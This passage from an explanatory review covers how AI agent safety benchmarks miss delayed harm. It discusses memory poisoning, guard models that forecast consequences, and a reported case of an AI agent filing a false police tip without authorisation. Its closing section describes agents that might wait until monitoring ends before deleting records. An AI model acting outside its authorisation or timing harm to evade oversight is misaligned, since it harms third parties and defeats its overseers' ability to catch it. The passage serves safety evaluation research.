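The routine conversations led to average total scores of 3.9 to 6.7, depending on the model, equivalent to one or two changes like the one in the example. A malicious message often made little difference. With Kimi K2.5, the most effective kind of attack raised the score only from 4.5 to 4.6. Fifty conversations based on real users' chats scored lower but still produced some risky notes with every model.

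The score predicts later harm but doesn't measure it, because Xu and colleagues reset the agent's files after every conversation and so never observed whether a risky note led to a harmful act. The score catches most of the changes that human reviewers considered risky, but it also flags many they thought minor.

Xu and colleagues also tested a guard that reviews each change to the agent's memory and reverses the dangerous ones. When three models voted, the guard reduced the average score to 0.14 or less. But it also reversed about half or more of the harmless changes, so the agent would forget much of what its user wanted it to remember. They suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead.

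*MemSecBench* (2026) plants malicious content in an agent's memory through an ordinary task, then checks whether the agent later retrieves it and whether this causes harm outside the agent, for instance in a file or an online service. It also tests whether the memory can be repaired. This comes much closer to tracking later consequences than scoring how risky an agent's notes are, but the harm comes from an attacker rather than the agent's own carelessness. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, likewise argues that tests should follow stored information over its whole life, including recovery from bad memories, instead of only checking whether an agent can recall it.

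### Models that forecast delayed harm

If a late harm is predictable, a second model can look for it before the agent acts. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guard that uses a language model to describe the likely consequences of each proposed action. In one of their examples, an agent upgrades a computer's main version of Python to run a project. This solves the immediate problem but can break other programs that need the old version.

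The guard makes two predictions about a proposed action. The short-term one is how the screen will change next. The long-term one is whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle that is hard to undo, or lead away from the user's goal. The guard doesn't simulate later steps to make the long-term prediction, because errors would build up. If either predicted outcome would break a safety policy, the agent has to propose a different action.

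In the experiments by Chen, Liao and colleagues, "long-term" refers to a type of task, not a measured delay. They classed every attack through malicious text as short-term. They split the tasks in which the agent itself might misbehave between short-term and long-term, and the long-term tasks included storing passwords in plain text and writing insecure code. These are reasonable examples of acts that cause harm later, but no test continued until the harm occurred.

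On the long-term tasks, an agent without a guard followed the safety policies in 93.2 per cent of cases. With the guard, the rate was 100 per cent in one set of results and 99 per cent in another. The unguarded agent's rate fits three failures in 44 tasks, which left little room for improvement. Removing the long-term prediction lowered the rate to 93.1 per cent. The drop is consistent with a benefit from foresight, but three tasks are too few to establish one.

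Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, provide stronger evidence. They trained a guard to do two things with an unfinished run: write a summary of what the agent will probably do next, and then use this summary to decide whether the run is safe. During training, a summary earned a higher reward if it matched what really followed and if it helped the guard make the right decision. Xiong and colleagues tested the guard on the 570 cases of LPS-Bench, with Qwen3-32B as the agent:

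| Guard | Failure rate | Failures in 570 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.842 | 480 |
| The same model before training | 0.323 | 184 |
| Trained without forecasting | 0.211 | 120 |
| Trained with forecasting, used without it | 0.163 | 93 |
| Forecasting in training and use | 0.075 | 43 |
| Given the true continuation instead of a forecast | 0.053 | 30 |

A guard trained without forecasting prevents 360 of the 480 failures, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on forecasting. Adding forecasting prevents another 77, almost two thirds of the remaining failures, which is a large improvement for a developer who already uses a guard.

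A guard could reach a failure rate of zero by stopping every run, so evaluations also need to measure its effect on ordinary work. On a separate benchmark, the agent completed 68 per cent of harmless tasks with the full guard, the same as with no guard, but only 53 per cent with the guard trained without forecasting. Forecasting therefore seems to help the guard recognise safe runs as well as dangerous ones. Xiong and colleagues trained and evaluated each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

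The guard was much less reliable early in a run. When it could see only the first quarter of each run, the failure rate on LPS-Bench was 0.498. It detects many dangers shortly before they become serious, which is useful when the harmful act is still to come, but the server agent's harmful act is its first.

### Are simulated futures a sound measure?

The "true continuation" in this experiment is the rest of the recorded run, so the guard learns to predict what the agent will do before the run ends, and perhaps the immediate result. It gets no example of a disk that fills a week later unless the simulated run includes that week.

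The environment these agents act in is also simulated. LPS-Bench uses mock tools with prepared responses, so a command to switch off a routine may return a success message, but no logs accumulate. For JANUS's training data, one language model played the agent and another generated the results of its actions. GPT-5.5 then labelled the runs as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. If none of these models predicts that a certain setting will eventually fill the disk, the resulting outage will be missing from both the simulation and the labels. A guard trained on this data can then score well and still fail to detect the harm.

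The training data may also resemble the test too closely. Xiong and colleagues cite LPS-Bench for their list of mistakes that agents make by themselves, and the two lists are almost the same: missed dependencies, overly literal obedience, false assumptions and wasteful plans. The guard improved most on LPS-Bench. It may do less well on kinds of harm that are on neither list, though this doesn't mean that it had seen the test cases.

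Simulated futures are useful for comparing guards and finding obvious failures without damaging anything real, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent would cause late harm in actual use. A developer could get better evidence by comparing forecasts with what happens in a working copy of the system. This can be quick for software. For example, a developer can generate 200 hours' worth of log files in a few minutes and see whether the disk fills. The behaviour of customers, colleagues and attackers is much harder to speed up.

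### A false tip to the police

A 2026 case shows how long an immediate side effect can go unnoticed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to WPXI's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), Claude filled in a form on the site saying it might have information about one of the killings.

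Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the tip. Anthropic also described the case that month in a report on unintended actions by its models. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but a believable one could have wasted weeks of detectives' work and given a family false hope.

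The false statement was complete on 18 July but was discovered late. A check like those in SABENCH could have flagged it the same day, because nobody had authorised Claude to give information to the police. An inspection of Claude's computer might have found nothing wrong, since the side effect was on someone else's website. A developer who waits for complaints may wait a long time, because the people affected often can't tell that an AI agent was responsible.

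### What current tests leave out

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) classified 40 benchmarks by six features, including how realistic the environment is and how the test assigns scores. None of the six is when the harm appears. They also compared the rankings of 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agree. A good result on a test of immediate harm is therefore weak evidence that an agent would do well on a test of late harm.

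The most obvious gap is the lack of follow-up after the task. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that when chatbots give personal advice, tests of a single conversation miss harms that build up over weeks, such as regret, growing dependence on the chatbot or withdrawal from other people. Researchers have to contact users again later to find these harms, because no program can find them in a file.

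How long to follow up depends on how late the harms tend to appear. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 200 hours, 11 per cent of the harms would be found within one day, 63 per cent within 200 hours, and 95 per cent within 600 hours. A longer follow-up also picks up more problems that the agent didn't cause, so the developer needs a comparison with similar systems that the agent never touched, as in SafeLife.

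Even a test with a long follow-up would have to decide how to add up harms at different dates. The benchmarks described here report whether a violation or harm occurred, or how serious a risky change was, without weighting it by date. Suppose agent A causes two outages immediately and agent B causes three outages 200 hours later, all equally bad:

| How the evaluator counts outages | Agent A | Agent B | Agent that looks safer |
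|---|---|---|---|
| Within a window of 176 hours | 2 | 0 | B |
| With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour | 2 | 0.40 | B |
| With a discount factor of 0.999 per hour | 2 | 2.46 | A |
| In full, whatever the date | 2 | 3 | A |

If an evaluator includes the date of each harm in the published results, readers can apply whatever discount factor they can defend, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one of these rows for everyone.

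None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent delays violations until the evaluation is over. An agent that starts its violations at step 459, as in the growing safety budget example, would show no violations in a 450-step test. Making the test longer doesn't solve this problem if the agent knows the new end date and can wait for it.

A developer could use a sandbox to test whether an agent delays harmful actions until monitoring ends. The developer would tell the agent when monitoring will end, then secretly keep recording. Suppose the agent is told that monitoring ends at step 100 in half of the runs and at step 300 in the other half, while recording continues to step 400 in all of them. An agent that starts deleting customer records soon after step 100 in the first group and soon after step 300 in the second is waiting for monitoring to stop. If it starts at step 200 in both groups,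 when the disk is full, it is more likely waiting until deletion is useful.
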